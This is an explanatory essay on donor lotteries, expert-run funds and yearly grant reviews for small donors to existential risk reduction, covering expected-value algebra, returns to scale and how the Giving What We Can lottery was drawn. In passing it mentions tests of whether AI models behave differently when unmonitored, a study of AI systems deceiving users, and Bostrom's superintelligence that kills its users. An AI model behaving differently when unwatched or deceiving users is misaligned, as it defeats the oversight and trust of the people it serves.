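# Donor lotteries, expert-run funds and yearly grant reviews as ways to fund existential risk reduction

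## The problem of a donor with little time

A donor has $1,000 to give toward reducing existential risk and a few free evenings to choose a recipient. Many organisations and individual researchers are seeking funding, but she knows few of them by name and isn't trained to judge their plans. She can pick one herself, or she can leave some of the work to others by entering a donor lottery, giving to a fund run by experts, or following a published yearly review. People have debated the merits of these options for about a decade within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

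In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A virus that killed every human would qualify, but on his account a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not, because humanity as a whole could recover. His list of candidates already included a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. In his example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

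AI safety work is the effort to prevent disasters and lesser harms from advanced AI. Some of it is technical, such as designing a test that shows whether a model behaves differently when nobody appears to be monitoring it. The rest is work on policy and institutions, such as drafting rules on what a company must check before releasing a model.

### What research costs on a small gift

Nobody can be sure what a single gift in this field will achieve, so donors tend to compare options by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability. A training course with a one-in-ten chance of producing 20 researchers has an expected value of two researchers. Better research improves these estimates and may lead to a better choice, but it takes time that the donor could spend on other things.

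Suppose the donor could work extra hours at $30 each and give the pay away. If she spends twelve hours reading instead, she gives $360 less. Suppose also that the reading leads her to a charity that does 25% more good per dollar than her first guess. Deere and Vollmer (2020), in *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, suggest a gain of about that size for someone who moves to a more effective organisation within the same area. On a gift of $1,000, that improvement is worth an extra $250, so she would have done more good by working the twelve hours and giving everything to her first guess. On these assumptions, the gain justifies only about eight hours of research for a $1,000 gift, but more than 800 hours for a $100,000 gift.

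Whether the research is worth her time depends on how much it improves her choice. If it doubled the value of her gift, as Deere and Vollmer assume in their main example, 33 hours would be worth spending. They also mention gains of more than ten times, but for a person who switches causes, say from a health charity in a rich country to one working in global health, and the donor here has already chosen her cause. All of these figures are guesses from an article promoting that year's donor lottery, though Deere and Vollmer had spoken to earlier winners and thought more research probably did improve the choice. It is also unclear whether a few evenings are enough to get any of these gains. Deere and Vollmer expect longer study to help because it lets donors ask experts better questions, consider more speculative projects and rethink their own values, and little of that fits into the hours after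 work.

Carl Shulman (2016) argues in *Creating donor advised fund lottery* that it is hard to justify 1,000 hours of research for a $1,000 donation. Even if the research doubled the good the gift did, the gain would equal another $1,000 donated, or $1 per hour of research. Shulman acknowledges that a donor can make her research more valuable by publishing it for others to use, but some of it does not transfer. His example is a person who reads enough of the work of GiveWell, which evaluates charities mainly in global health, to trust its judgement. The next donor has to do much of the same reading to gain that trust.

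Researching a donation also takes other people's time. A donor who wants to know how much more money a charity needs may have to ask its staff, and a director who spends an hour answering questions about a $1,000 donation has less time for the charity's work. The conversation is easier for both the donor and the charity to justify when the donation is $100,000.

The donor may also want to ask the staff about counterfactual impact, the difference a gift makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a safety group needs $80,000 for a salary and a foundation will cover whatever sum is missing, the donor's $1,000 adds nothing to the group's budget. The foundation instead has $1,000 more to spend, and the impact of her gift is whatever the foundation does with that money. To work out that impact, she would have to know the foundation's plans as well as the charity's, and these can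 change quickly. Caleb Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, reports that funders are already considering how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

A small budget also limits what a donor can fund. Shulman points out that some opportunities have a minimum size, such as starting an organisation or creating a new position in one. Fifty donors could each pay a fiftieth of a salary, but somebody would have to bring them together, and the employer could hardly make an offer with only a few of the contributions in hand. This is an example of returns to scale, which describe how the good done per dollar changes as a single decision-maker directs more money. Returns increase if $100,000 can start a research group that a hundred separate gifts of $1,000 would not. They diminish if the first $50,000 lets a small group hire someone it badly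 needs and the next $50,000 buys only nicer offices.

### Why global health is an easier field for small donors

A person giving $1,000 to global health has no more time than a donor to existential risk, but she can rely on measured results. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is a large grantmaker that funds both fields, mainly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Among other successes, Coefficient Giving (2025) describes a fall in lead poisoning in Bangladesh. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, the country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. A donor can read a result like that in a few minutes and compare its cost with that of another programme.

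Nothing similar exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. When Coefficient Giving's goal is, for example, to lower the probability of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, its staff find formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating and rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. The underlying reason, which Bostrom gave in 2002, is that existential risks offer no opportunity to learn from errors, so trial and error cannot work. Success is also hard to see, because a donor who funded a vital project and a donor who funded a useless one would both observe another year without an existential catastrophe.

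The contrast is a matter of degree, because gains against lead can also take years to appear in population statistics. Coefficient Giving often judges those grants by earlier signs, such as the amount of lead in spices or paint. But researchers can later test whether reducing lead in spices lowered the lead in people's blood. No test will show whether fifty more trained researchers made a catastrophe less likely, so the donor has to rely on someone's argument that they did.

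She also has less history to go on. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimates that the AI safety field grew from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them in technical work. If these figures are roughly right, more than 60% of the field's positions were at most three years old, and many applicants had not had time to finish much that an outsider could inspect. When the applicant is a single researcher with a plan for the coming year and no organisation, there may be no annual report or audited accounts to read. The donor then has to judge whether the plan makes sense and whether the researcher can carry it out, which requires knowledge of the subject.

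Some projects might also do harm. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests and instead produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature. The virus does not infect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. This was pest control, not a safety project funded by a charity, so it is only an analogy for AI. The worry there is that a technique for making AI systems more obedient would also make them more useful, and so speed up the development it was meant to make safe. People disagree about how often this happens, but the possibility means the donor cannot assume that the worst result of her gift is no effect, as she more or less could if she paid for a bed net that nobody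 hung up.

### The organisations and the routes

Three organisations besides Coefficient Giving come up repeatedly. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and it ran the best-known donor lottery in the lottery's last years. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the effective altruism community and houses EA Funds, which pools donations into funds for particular causes and makes grants from them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for a few wealthy donors through the S-process, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses how much weight to give each evaluator. Coefficient Giving also offers to work with other funders, but only those who want to give more than $250,000 a year, which rules out a donor with $1,000.

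In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and one of them, drawn with a chance proportional to the gift, decides where the whole pot goes. A donor who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 1% chance of directing all of it, so she still directs $1,000 in expectation. She only has to research recipients if she wins, when the pot is large enough to justify weeks of work, and even then she can pass the decision to someone whose judgement she trusts. Shulman proposed holding the money in a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. Gifts to the account are irrevocable, and the donor can recommend grants from it but not order them. In the United States, a person can pay $5,000 into such an account in December, claim the tax deduction for that year, and recommend a recipient the following summer.

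An expert-run fund pools donations, and fund managers who know the field evaluate applications and help decide which ones get money. The donor only has to choose a fund. Her $1,000 might become part of a grant to a researcher she has never heard of. The best-known fund of this kind for existential risk was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which EA Funds ran from 2017 and which Parikh led when it closed. It covered the long-term future in general, though most of its grants in its last years concerned AI.

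With a yearly review, the donor still decides where her money goes. A reviewer spends weeks comparing charities, grants or funds and publishes the results, usually toward the end of the year, when many people donate. The donor reads the comparison in an evening, considers the reviewer's reasons, and sends her $1,000 directly to the organisation she finds most convincing. Reviewers can also evaluate the funds and advisers that select charities, as Giving What We Can's research team does, and recommend those that pass.

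The best-known lottery and the best-known fund have both ended. Giving What We Can held its last draw in January 2025 and said in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it hoped another organisation would take over the lottery. The managers of the LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund run by a new team. The arguments for and against each route apply equally to the new fund and to any future lottery, whether run by an organisation or a group of friends, because they concern the effort research takes, returns to scale and grantmakers' judgement.

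The closures left a small donor with less outside advice. Until 2026, Giving What We Can allocated its own pooled fund for this area through the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is also closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, its research team approached eight possible evaluators in 2026 and found only one available and ready for assessment, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. The team expected results on that fund by December and planned to evaluate a larger set, including the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027. Meanwhile, Giving What We Can's website lists both funds, and a third from the charity Founders Pledge, as promising options that it has not yet evaluated and does not recommend.

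## The case for donor lotteries

*Donor lotteries* (Shulman, 2016) makes the case with Alice, a donor whose $1,000 is too small to justify long research or to attract proposals for new projects. In Shulman's solution, Alice gives her $1,000 to the donor-advised fund of Bob, a larger donor, and they use a random number generator to give her a 1/100 chance of recommending where $100,000 from the fund should go. Otherwise, Bob allocates the fund without her.

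Alice can expect to do 99% less research, because she only does it if she wins. If she wins and $100,000 is still too little for what she wants to fund, she can enter another lottery with Carol, who is richer than Bob. Shulman thought many people who give less than $100,000 a year would do better to enter lotteries that turn them into a smaller number of medium-to-large donors.

### The argument in symbols

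Let *d* be the gift, *B* the pot, *h* the hours of research, *w* the cost of an hour, and *q*(*h*) the good done per dollar after *h* hours. Set *q*(0) = 1, so that a dollar given on a first guess does one unit of good. If an hour of research costs $30, each hour means giving up the 30 units of good that the money would have done if donated on a first guess.

A donor who gives directly achieves

*d*·*q*(*h*) − *w*·*h*

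A lottery entrant wins with probability *d*/*B*. If she wins, she directs the whole pot and pays for the research, which comes to *B*·*q*(*h*) − *w*·*h*. If she loses, she directs nothing and does no research. Her expected result is

(*d*/*B*)·[*B*·*q*(*h*) − *w*·*h*] = *d*·*q*(*h*) − (*d*/*B*)·*w*·*h*

The two expressions differ only in the research term. The lottery is better by (1 − *d*/*B*)·*w*·*h*, which is never negative and is zero if the donor does no research or if her gift is as large as the pot. So for any number of research hours, an entrant who plans that many does at least as well as a direct donor who chooses the same number.

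The lottery also changes how many hours of research are worthwhile. A direct donor giving *d* should continue until the benefit of another hour only just covers its cost, *w*. This happens when *d*·*q*′(*h*) = *w*, where *q*′(*h*) is the extra good per dollar from one more hour. For a winner allocating a pot of *B*, the condition is *B*·*q*′(*h*) = *w*. If time is worth $30 an hour, another hour must add at least 0.03 units of good per dollar for a $1,000 gift, but only 0.0003 for a $100,000 pot. If each hour of research teaches the donor less than the one before, the winner should research for longer.

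An invented example shows the size of the effect. Take *d* = $1,000, *B* = $100,000, *w* = $30 and

*q*(*h*) = 1 + 0.5·(1 − e^(−*h*/40))

On this curve, research can raise the good done per dollar by at most 50%, and the first 40 hours provide about 63% of that gain. For a donor with $1,000, the first hour is worth roughly $12 and costs $30, so she does no research and achieves 1,000. The lottery entrant plans about 149 hours of research if she wins, or nearly four weeks of full-time work, which would raise the good per dollar to 1.488. She has a 1% chance of winning, so her expected research time is only an hour and a half, and her expected research cost is 1% of $4,476. Subtracting that cost from 1,488 gives an expected result of about 1,443.

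Most of that 44% gain comes from the assumed curve. If research could improve the gift by at most 5%, a winner would study for about 57 hours and the entrant would expect to achieve about 1,021. If research were useless, both donors would achieve 1,000. The algebra therefore supports only the claim that entering is no worse under its assumptions. The size of the benefit depends on the curve, which nobody has measured. The algebra also assumes that entry costs nothing, that the last dollar of the pot does as much good as the first, and that the donor doesn't mind a 99% chance of directing nothing.

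### Saved effort, better choices and larger projects

The EA Forum entry *Donor lotteries* lists two benefits: less research effort per expected dollar, and access to projects that need more than the donor's whole budget. It helps to split the first benefit into saved time and better choices, because a donor can save time without choosing better.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, bases his case for donor lotteries only on the time they save. He was replying to *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (2025) by the pseudonymous critic AnonymousEAForumAccount, who thinks lotteries depend on winners being good at evaluating grants. Nanda writes that if he had ten times as much money, he could make all of his donations ten times larger and each dollar would do about as much good. He would therefore accept a 10% chance of having ten times as much to give and a 90% chance of having nothing.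 The expected good stays the same, and he only has to work out where to give if he wins. He calls the reason to do extra research "just a fun bonus", and if he won, he could still give the money to an expert-run fund.

In the invented example, a conscientious donor would spend ten hours on her choice however small the gift. She achieves about 811 if she gives directly and about 1,108 if she enters the lottery, although she would pick the same charities either way. Nanda's argument therefore doesn't depend on winners choosing well. But a lottery can't save a donor more time than she would have spent choosing. Someone who picks a charity in five minutes gains almost nothing, and filling in the entry form could easily take that long.

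It is harder to show that lottery winners make better grants. AnonymousEAForumAccount would be surprised if a random member of the effective altruism community could outperform a fund manager after 40 hours of research. The critic finds it more plausible after a few months, but argues that only a huge increase in impact could justify spending something like 500 hours on a pot of perhaps $100,000 to $200,000. "Huge" seems too strong at the $30 an hour used here, because 500 hours would cost $15,000 and the winner of a $150,000 pot would have to beat the fund by more than 10%. If the winner's time is worth $100 an hour, the required improvement rises to a third, which is a lot to expect of an amateur.

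She can also stop after a week and give the pot to the fund. The critic agrees that this option has some value but worries that winners will overrate their own ability, and that comparing the fund with the alternatives also takes time. The critic also complains that winners rarely publish their work. A commenter, Larks, replies that publication isn't necessary. If a winner checks recipients more carefully than the average entrant would have, more research goes into each dollar given, even if nobody else reads it.

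Jeff Kaufman used to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022), he recalls having enough money to justify substantial research but not doing very much. The research he did left his views unchanged, and he expects that he gave to the same places he would have chosen with a far smaller budget. In the terms of the formula, his *q*(*h*) was nearly flat. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who provided the money for the first donor lottery, replied that in the two wins he knew most about, the outcome was very different from what the winner would otherwise have funded. This evidence consists of only three anecdotes, and Christiano's two don't show that the winners made better choices.

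Kaufman would also prefer that a donor who expects to find something better than the standard recommendations do the research and publish it. If her report redirected $99,000 of other people's gifts, she would have as much reason to do the research as the winner of a $100,000 pot. But it is hard to get people to follow the advice. A commenter called weeatquince had recently published research of this kind and found that it moved less money than hoped. Weeatquince had a long list of projects that deserved funding and nowhere near enough money to fund them, and was much more likely to enter a lottery as a result.

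The remaining benefit is that the winner can fund projects that need a minimum sum. Another of Kaufman's commenters, Sanjay, argues that $200,000 typically achieves more than a hundred times as much as $2,000. A charity can act on the larger sum at once, but $2,000 may sit in its account until enough other gifts arrive. How much this matters depends on what Sanjay calls the unit of action. For many organisations the unit is a salary, but a charity that hands out bed nets might be able to provide another batch with $2,000.

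The argument is weaker for a charity with many donors. Suppose it hires someone each time it has collected another $100,000. A gift of $1,000 then has about a 1% chance of triggering a hire, so its expected effect is a hundredth of a new employee, much as if the donor had entered a lottery. The money may sit unused until the next hire, but this delay usually does little harm. Minimum size matters most when nobody else is contributing, as with a researcher who would leave a university post to start a new group if one person promised the first year's budget.

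### Why the other entrants' plans don't matter to an entrant

A donor may dislike the thought that a stranger will probably decide where her money goes. Shulman considers ten people who each put in $10,000. Each entrant has a 90% chance of losing, in which case her $10,000 goes to a charity somebody else prefers, and a 10% chance of winning, in which case she directs $90,000 of other people's money. Her expected loss and expected gain are both $9,000, so on average she makes no net transfer to the other entrants' charities. This is true even if she considers all nine of their choices worthless.

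The point is even clearer when the pot is a block, a sum fixed in advance, and a backstop funder guarantees it and holds every number that no entrant has bought. If one entrant has 5% of the numbers in a $100,000 block and Alice then buys 1%, the first entrant's chance is still 5%, because Alice's numbers come from the backstop funder's share. The funder receives a certain $1,000 and gives up a 1% chance of directing $100,000, and nobody else is affected. Nanda makes the same point by comparing the lottery to roulette, where a player has no reason to ask how the other players would spend their winnings.

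This point is easy to miss. Matthew Dahlhausen, commenting on Kaufman's post, initially proposed that a donor should enter only if the average winner would share her values and choose at least as well as she would. He imagined a lottery whose other entrants wanted to build monuments to Cthulhu, dye cats purple and plant more shrubs in their neighbourhood. After another commenter, Linch, objected, Dahlhausen added that these were not necessarily good reasons to stay out, and limited his conditions to donors less comfortable with random or speculative impact.

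The other entrants' plans still matter in some cases. Shulman gives the example of a pool whose other members would fund something harmful and would do more harm per dollar with a larger sum. If ten people pool their money without a backstop funder, each helps the other nine reach that larger sum, so a donor should not join a pool with people who want money for dangerous virus experiments. Entrants' plans also matter to anyone who promotes lotteries. Alice only has to compare how she would give a small sum with how she would give a large one, but someone who persuades a thousand donors to enter has to consider whether the few winners will spend the money better than the thousand would have separately.

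### Diminishing returns and attitudes to risk

Shulman makes the clearest case against entering. Suppose a donor wants to give $10,000 to an organisation whose budget is $50,000. The organisation would probably much prefer $10,000 for certain to a 10% chance of $100,000, since it could put the smaller sum to good use and might struggle to spend twice its annual budget well. In general, let *V*(*x*) be the good that a donor can do with *x* dollars. Giving *d* dollars directly achieves *V*(*d*), while entering them in a lottery with a pot of *B* dollars achieves (*d*/*B*)·*V*(*B*) on average. Leaving aside research costs, the lottery is better only if the average dollar does more good when the donor gives away the whole pot than when they give *d* directly.

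A winner can avoid part of this loss by giving to several recipients. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first $30,000 given to the small organisation does 1.5 units of good per dollar and any further money does 0.5, while the donor's next-best recipients do 1. A direct gift of $10,000 does 15,000 units of good. A 10% chance of giving the organisation $100,000 does 8,000 in expectation. If the winner instead gives it $30,000 and sends the other $70,000 elsewhere, the expected good rises to 11,500 units. The lottery would match the direct gift only if the winner's research found uses for the $70,000 as good as the organisation's first dollars, so a donor who already knows of an exceptional small project would do better to fund it directly.

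The organisation could also be left short of money if its supporters all entered a lottery and lost. Shulman suggests that its supporters hold a lottery among themselves, so that the winner already supports the organisation and can study it properly before deciding how much it should receive.

Most donors give to larger pools of money, where returns fall much more slowly. *Counterfactual Giving*, a philosophy paper about planning donations around an uncertain income, compares the median salary of an American lawyer, $145,760 in 2023, with total American charitable giving of $557 billion that year. Even at a well-known organisation such as the Red Cross, a gift of the entire salary would change the organisation's total by less than a third of a percentage point. The paper concludes that, for typical donors, doubling a gift does about twice as much good, as long as the contribution is small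 relative to the pool. AI safety is a much smaller pool than American charity as a whole, but $100,000 would pay for perhaps one extra person in a field that McAleese estimated at about 1,100 people. Returns seem unlikely to fall far over that range for a lottery winner who can choose among many projects, though they could fall quickly within one small specialism.

Even with constant returns, a donor might dislike the gamble. A risk-neutral donor values a gamble at its average, so to her a 1% chance of directing $100,000 is as good as directing $1,000 for certain. Few people treat their own spending that way. In the paper's example, a $4,000 laptop is not four times as nice as a $1,000 one, but a $4,000 gift plausibly does about four times as much good. The paper also describes preferring a guaranteed decent retirement to a 70% chance of one twice as good and a 30% chance of none. For charity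 the preference reverses, and a 70% chance of funding 2,000 scholarships is better than funding 1,000 for certain. That gamble funds 1,400 scholarships on average, so accepting it does not require full risk neutrality.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can reasonably be cautious with charitable money. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* examines how attitudes to risk and to unknown probabilities affect the choice between a programme that will very likely do some good and one with a tiny chance of doing far more. Its examples of the second kind include a programme that makes nuclear annihilation slightly less likely.

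Caution is a weaker objection to donor lotteries when the cause is existential risk reduction, because a direct gift already has only a small chance of making a difference. Suppose each $1,000 lowers the probability of a catastrophe by one in a billion, up to the size of a $100,000 pot. A donor who enters the lottery with $1,000 has a 1% chance of lowering the probability by a hundred in a billion, which comes to one in a billion overall, the same as if she had given the money directly. If she cares only about whether the catastrophe happens, she has no reason to prefer the direct gift, however cautious she is. Caution matters if she also wants to be sure of having paid for something herself. Many donors do want that, and it's a reason to give part of the money directly.

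### What can go wrong when one person decides

Lorenzo Buonanno, who won a $500,000 donor lottery, strongly favours the idea but warns that winning has left him "extremely biased". In a comment on Kaufman's post, he describes several dangers he considers more serious than Kaufman's main complaint, that lotteries are hard to explain to other people.

Buonanno begins with the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each launch a project on their own, a harmful project is likely to go ahead because only one of them has to misjudge it. He thinks the problem is especially serious in funding for the long-term future, where people often can't tell whether a project would do good or harm overall. For example, a grantmaker might reject a study of how AI systems could deceive their users because it would help the wrong people, and a less careful funder might then pay for it.

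A lottery reduces the risk that donors fund a cheap harmful project but increases the risk that they fund an expensive one. Suppose ten donors have $10,000 each, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a certain harmful project for a good one. If the project costs $10,000 and they give separately, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them funds it. If they hold a lottery, the chance is 10%, because only the winner's judgement counts. If the project costs $100,000, donors giving separately would fund it only if all ten made the same mistake, which is extremely unlikely, while the chance with a lottery is still 10%.

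A winner can reduce that risk by asking other funders whether they have already rejected a project, and why. People are more likely to answer her when she has $100,000 to give. The charity that holds the money can also refuse her recommendation, since a donor-advised fund is legally free to ignore it. But Shulman expects refusals only in exceptional cases, and a charity's usual checks are better at catching an ineligible recipient than a research project with subtle dangers.

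Buonanno also worries that a single draw could narrow the range of values the money serves. If half the entrants care only about insect suffering and half only about mental health, it might be best to divide the pot between the two causes, but one draw could send all of it to one. Donors to existential risk reduction might be split between AI and pandemics. Each group still directs its fair share on average, and repeated draws bring the actual shares closer to that average, though slowly. If each side has a 50% chance in every draw, there is about an 11% chance that one of them wins at least eight out of ten. An unlucky run matters little if larger funders already support both causes, but a good deal if pandemic groups depend on these donors and have to dismiss staff after three bad years.

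Christiano argues that donor lotteries give more people a meaningful influence on how charity is done than a system in which small donors defer to a central recommender whose work they often can't check. He would rather have evaluators answer to a tenth as many donors, each with ten times as long to examine their work. A donor with $10,000 mostly has to rely on a fund's reputation, while a lottery winner with $500,000 can investigate the fund. Buonanno says that after his win he asked knowledgeable people about the available funds and evaluators, and learned that one he might otherwise have given to was probably unreliable at the time.

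Local knowledge is a stronger reason not to enter a lottery. A doctoral student in AI safety may know that a colleague needs $3,000 to finish an experiment, and large funders may never hear of it. Shulman considers lotteries least attractive for a donor like this, who has knowledge that others lack and would otherwise provide a large part of a small budget. A lottery held through a donor-advised fund can also pay only registered charities. This rules out informal help to individuals, for which he notes that local knowledge is especially important. The student can fund her colleague and enter the lottery with any money left over.

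Splitting the money also lets donors keep practising how to judge charities. People learn this by choosing between charities, but nearly all lottery entrants lose and so have no choice to make. Shulman accepts that donors should avoid lotteries entirely if practice and the example set to others are valuable enough and the advantages of size are small enough. Otherwise, he suggests giving a smaller amount to a best guess and putting the rest into the lottery. Christiano suggests that most people give a token amount directly, perhaps 10%, while Buonanno recommends an even split for most. Any split saves less research time than putting everything into the lottery, because the donor still has to choose a recipient every year, but she can choose quickly.

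Finally, because only a small part of the pot was ever hers, a winner might treat it like "monopoly money", as Buonanno puts it, and forget how many lives it affects. In the invented example, a winner who gives the pot to her first guess without doing any research does as much good per dollar as the direct donor, who did none either. Carelessness makes the lottery worse than direct giving only if she chooses something worse than her first guess, such as a friend's hobby project that she would never have funded from her own savings. Shulman advises winners to publish how they are making the decision and ask for feedback, which would make such a grant embarrassing.

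### How large the pot should be

Shulman recommends that small donors use lotteries to reach the range of $50,000 to $500,000 and gives several reasons for stopping there. If all the donations in effective altruism went into a single foundation, one catastrophe could affect all of them. A controversial grant would damage the whole pool, and a complicated one would take up the time of managers responsible for everything else. A single pool would also try fewer approaches and miss small opportunities that only local people know about. Extra lottery rounds that raise the pot into the millions carry a high risk of missing the best small projects and running into diminishing returns. Shulman allows that these rounds might make sense for someone who sees strong, neglected opportunities to create new organisations.

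The invented example also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first increases in pot size. The table shows what a donor with $1,000 can expect from pots of different sizes if she plans the best number of research hours for each.

| Pot | Hours of research if she wins | Expected good from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (direct gift) | 0 | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 57 | 1,209 |
| $50,000 | 121 | 1,403 |
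| $100,000 | 149 | 1,443 |
| $500,000 | 214 | 1,485 |
| $1,000,000 | 241 | 1,492 |

Moving from $100,000 to $1 million adds only 49 units, because with $100,000 she has already learned nearly everything the curve allows. If the larger pot did a little over 3% less good per dollar, the gain would disappear. The table leaves out projects with a high minimum size, which are the main reason to want more than $100,000. Buonanno thinks opportunities between about $50,000 and $1 million may be too large for very small funders and too small for very large ones. He adds that professional grantmakers do cover this range but disagree about where the next $100,000 should go.

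In 2022 Christiano found it plausible that a philanthropist with $10 million should enter a lottery with a large foundation, if the foundation offered one, for a chance to direct $100 million. He would defer to funders and charities on whether this would be healthy for the field. The winner could hire a research team, but if the philanthropist lost, the field would have one fewer independent funder. That would matter to the funder's grantees because the field has few large donors.

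### Casinos and risky investments

A donor can get a small chance of a large sum without a donor lottery. Two years before he and Christiano set one up, Shulman (2014) proposed in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors* that small donors could gamble in Las Vegas or on Wall Street. Any fair gamble with a 1/*n* chance of multiplying the money by *n* would work. The practical question is how much of the expected donation is lost to fees, taxes and the house's profit.

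A donor who tries to win a larger sum to give away at roulette loses about 5% on average, before tax. On a wheel with a single zero, she can put $1,000 on one number and, if it comes up, put the resulting $36,000 on a group of twelve numbers. She ends up with $108,000 about 0.88% of the time, which is worth about $947 on average. Shulman announced cheaper terms for the first donor lottery. A $1,000 contribution bought a 1% chance of directing $99,000, and the 1% held back from the full $100,000 compensated Christiano for the risk to his fund. A lottery donor's contribution also goes into a charitable account before the draw, so she can't keep the money if she wins.

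Shulman found in his 2014 paper that costs were lowest when the donor used investments. For example, she could buy options, contracts that usually expire worthless but pay many times their price if a share rises far enough. But he wrote in a comment on his 2016 post that the donor needs the right financial accounts, loses money on average and deals with various hassles. Another commenter thought that assets resembling lottery tickets tend to be expensive. The donor could also save, but at $1,000 a year and without investment returns, she would need a century to reach $100,000.

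Investments whose returns depend on the stock market have a further drawback. If many donors hold options that pay out in a boom, they all become large donors in the same year, when other donors are also rich and the best projects may already have funding. In a crash, they all have nothing to give. For this reason, *Against much financial risk tolerance* limits one of its arguments for risky investing to philanthropists who are small relative to their field and to idiosyncratic risk, which affects one company rather than the whole market. A startup's success is only partly independent of the market. A lottery draw is completely independent of it, so a donor is no more likely than usual to win when other donors are rich.

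## How a donor lottery is run

The organiser of a donor lottery stops taking entries on the close date. Every payment must arrive by the lock date, and the organiser then gives each entrant a range of numbers. On the draw date, a public random number decides who wins. For the last lottery, these dates were 8, 22 and 29 January 2025 (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024, *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*). The two weeks between the close and lock dates gave slow bank transfers time to clear, and any payment that missed the lock date would count toward the next lottery.

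### Entries, tickets and the winning number

An entry is an ordinary donation to a charity. According to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lotteries In Depth*, entrants got the same tax benefits as the organisation's other donors, whether they won or lost, and the receipt showed the date of payment, not of the draw. Card fees reduced the size of an entry. Gift Aid, which lets a charity reclaim tax on donations from British taxpayers, increased it by 25%, so a $1,000 donation with no fees became a $1,250 entry.

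Entrants could deduct their donations in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. In *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, Kuhn and Baka (2022) suggested that donors elsewhere still consider entering, because a winner might find a project so much better than the tax-deductible charities in her own country that the lost deduction would not matter.

In Giving What We Can's example, three people enter a lottery with a $100,000 block. The organiser has about 1.1 trillion numbers and gives each entrant a share in proportion to their gift. The backstop funder holds the rest.

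| Holder | Gift | Chance of winning | Numbers held, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $20,000 | 20% | 0 to 219.9 |
| Bob | $10,000 | 10% | 219.9 to 329.9 |
| Carol | $30,000 | 30% | 329.9 to 659.7 |
| Backstop funder | – | 40% | 659.7 to 1,099.5 |

The winning number comes from the Randomness Beacon, a service on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a long random string every minute. The organiser takes the first ten characters of the string for the minute of the draw. The string is in hexadecimal, which counts in sixteens and uses the letters A to F as extra digits, so ten characters can represent any whole number from 0 to 1,099,511,627,775. At midday UTC on 1 December 2017, the string began 02FDF3FCCE, which is 12,850,560,206 in decimal. That number is in Alice's range, so she would win.

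Nobody at the charity chooses the number, and the entrants already know their ranges, so they can check the result themselves. NIST also signs each string and includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. Shulman explained when he announced the first lottery that this prevents even NIST from changing an old string without anyone noticing.

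These checks are one reason the organisers allowed anonymous winners. In the comments on *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (Deere, 2017), a reader pointed out that most American states don't let lottery winners hide their names. Shulman replied that publicity protects players from an organiser who could rig the draw, for example by letting relatives win, and that a charity using the NIST beacon can't control the number. An entrant can verify that her own numbers lost, but she can't tell whether an anonymous ticket belongs to a real donor, so she still has to trust the organiser's accounts.

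In January 2019, a week before a draw, the beacon was offline because of a US government shutdown. Deere set out a replacement in *Announcing an updated drawing protocol for the EffectiveAltruism.org donor lotteries* (2019). He would take the published data on the first large earthquakes after the draw time, including their location and depth, and hash the digits to get the winning numbers. He promised to use this method even if the beacon came back, but when it did, three days before the draw, he consulted several people and returned to the beacon. The change could not have favoured anyone, because the earthquakes had not happened and NIST had not generated the string.

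### What the backstop funder risks

Alice, Bob and Carol have paid in only $60,000. If one of them wins, the backstop funder has to add $40,000 to complete the pot. If the winning number is in the funder's range, the funder decides where their $60,000 goes. The funder therefore has a 60% chance of losing $40,000 and a 40% chance of gaining $60,000, which averages out to zero.

Suppose Dave enters with $50,000. The first $40,000 buys all the remaining numbers in the block, and the other $10,000 opens a second $100,000 block. The same winning number decides both blocks. Dave holds the top 40% of the numbers in the first block and the bottom 10% in the second, so he has a 50% chance of winning overall but can't win both. The winning number in the example is in the bottom 2% of the range, so Alice wins the first block and Dave wins the second. Each recommends $100,000 in grants.

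The four entrants have paid in a total of $110,000, so the funder provides the other $90,000. This is an unlucky result for the funder, who had a 90% chance of keeping the second block and directing Dave's extra $10,000. However many people enter, the funder can't lose more than the size of one block, because only the last block can have unsold numbers and entrants pay for the earlier ones in full. A reply to *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* gives the example of $150,000 in entries, where the funder has a 50% chance of having to add $50,000 to the second block and no other risk of loss.

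Another reader asked why the organisers didn't use a single pot that could keep growing. The funder would then owe nothing once entries passed $100,000, and donors could win more. Shulman answered that a surge of late entries might make the pot too large for small donors to use well, after the early entrants had already paid. A winner who wants more than $100,000 can ask to enter another lottery, but she can't shrink a pot that is too big.

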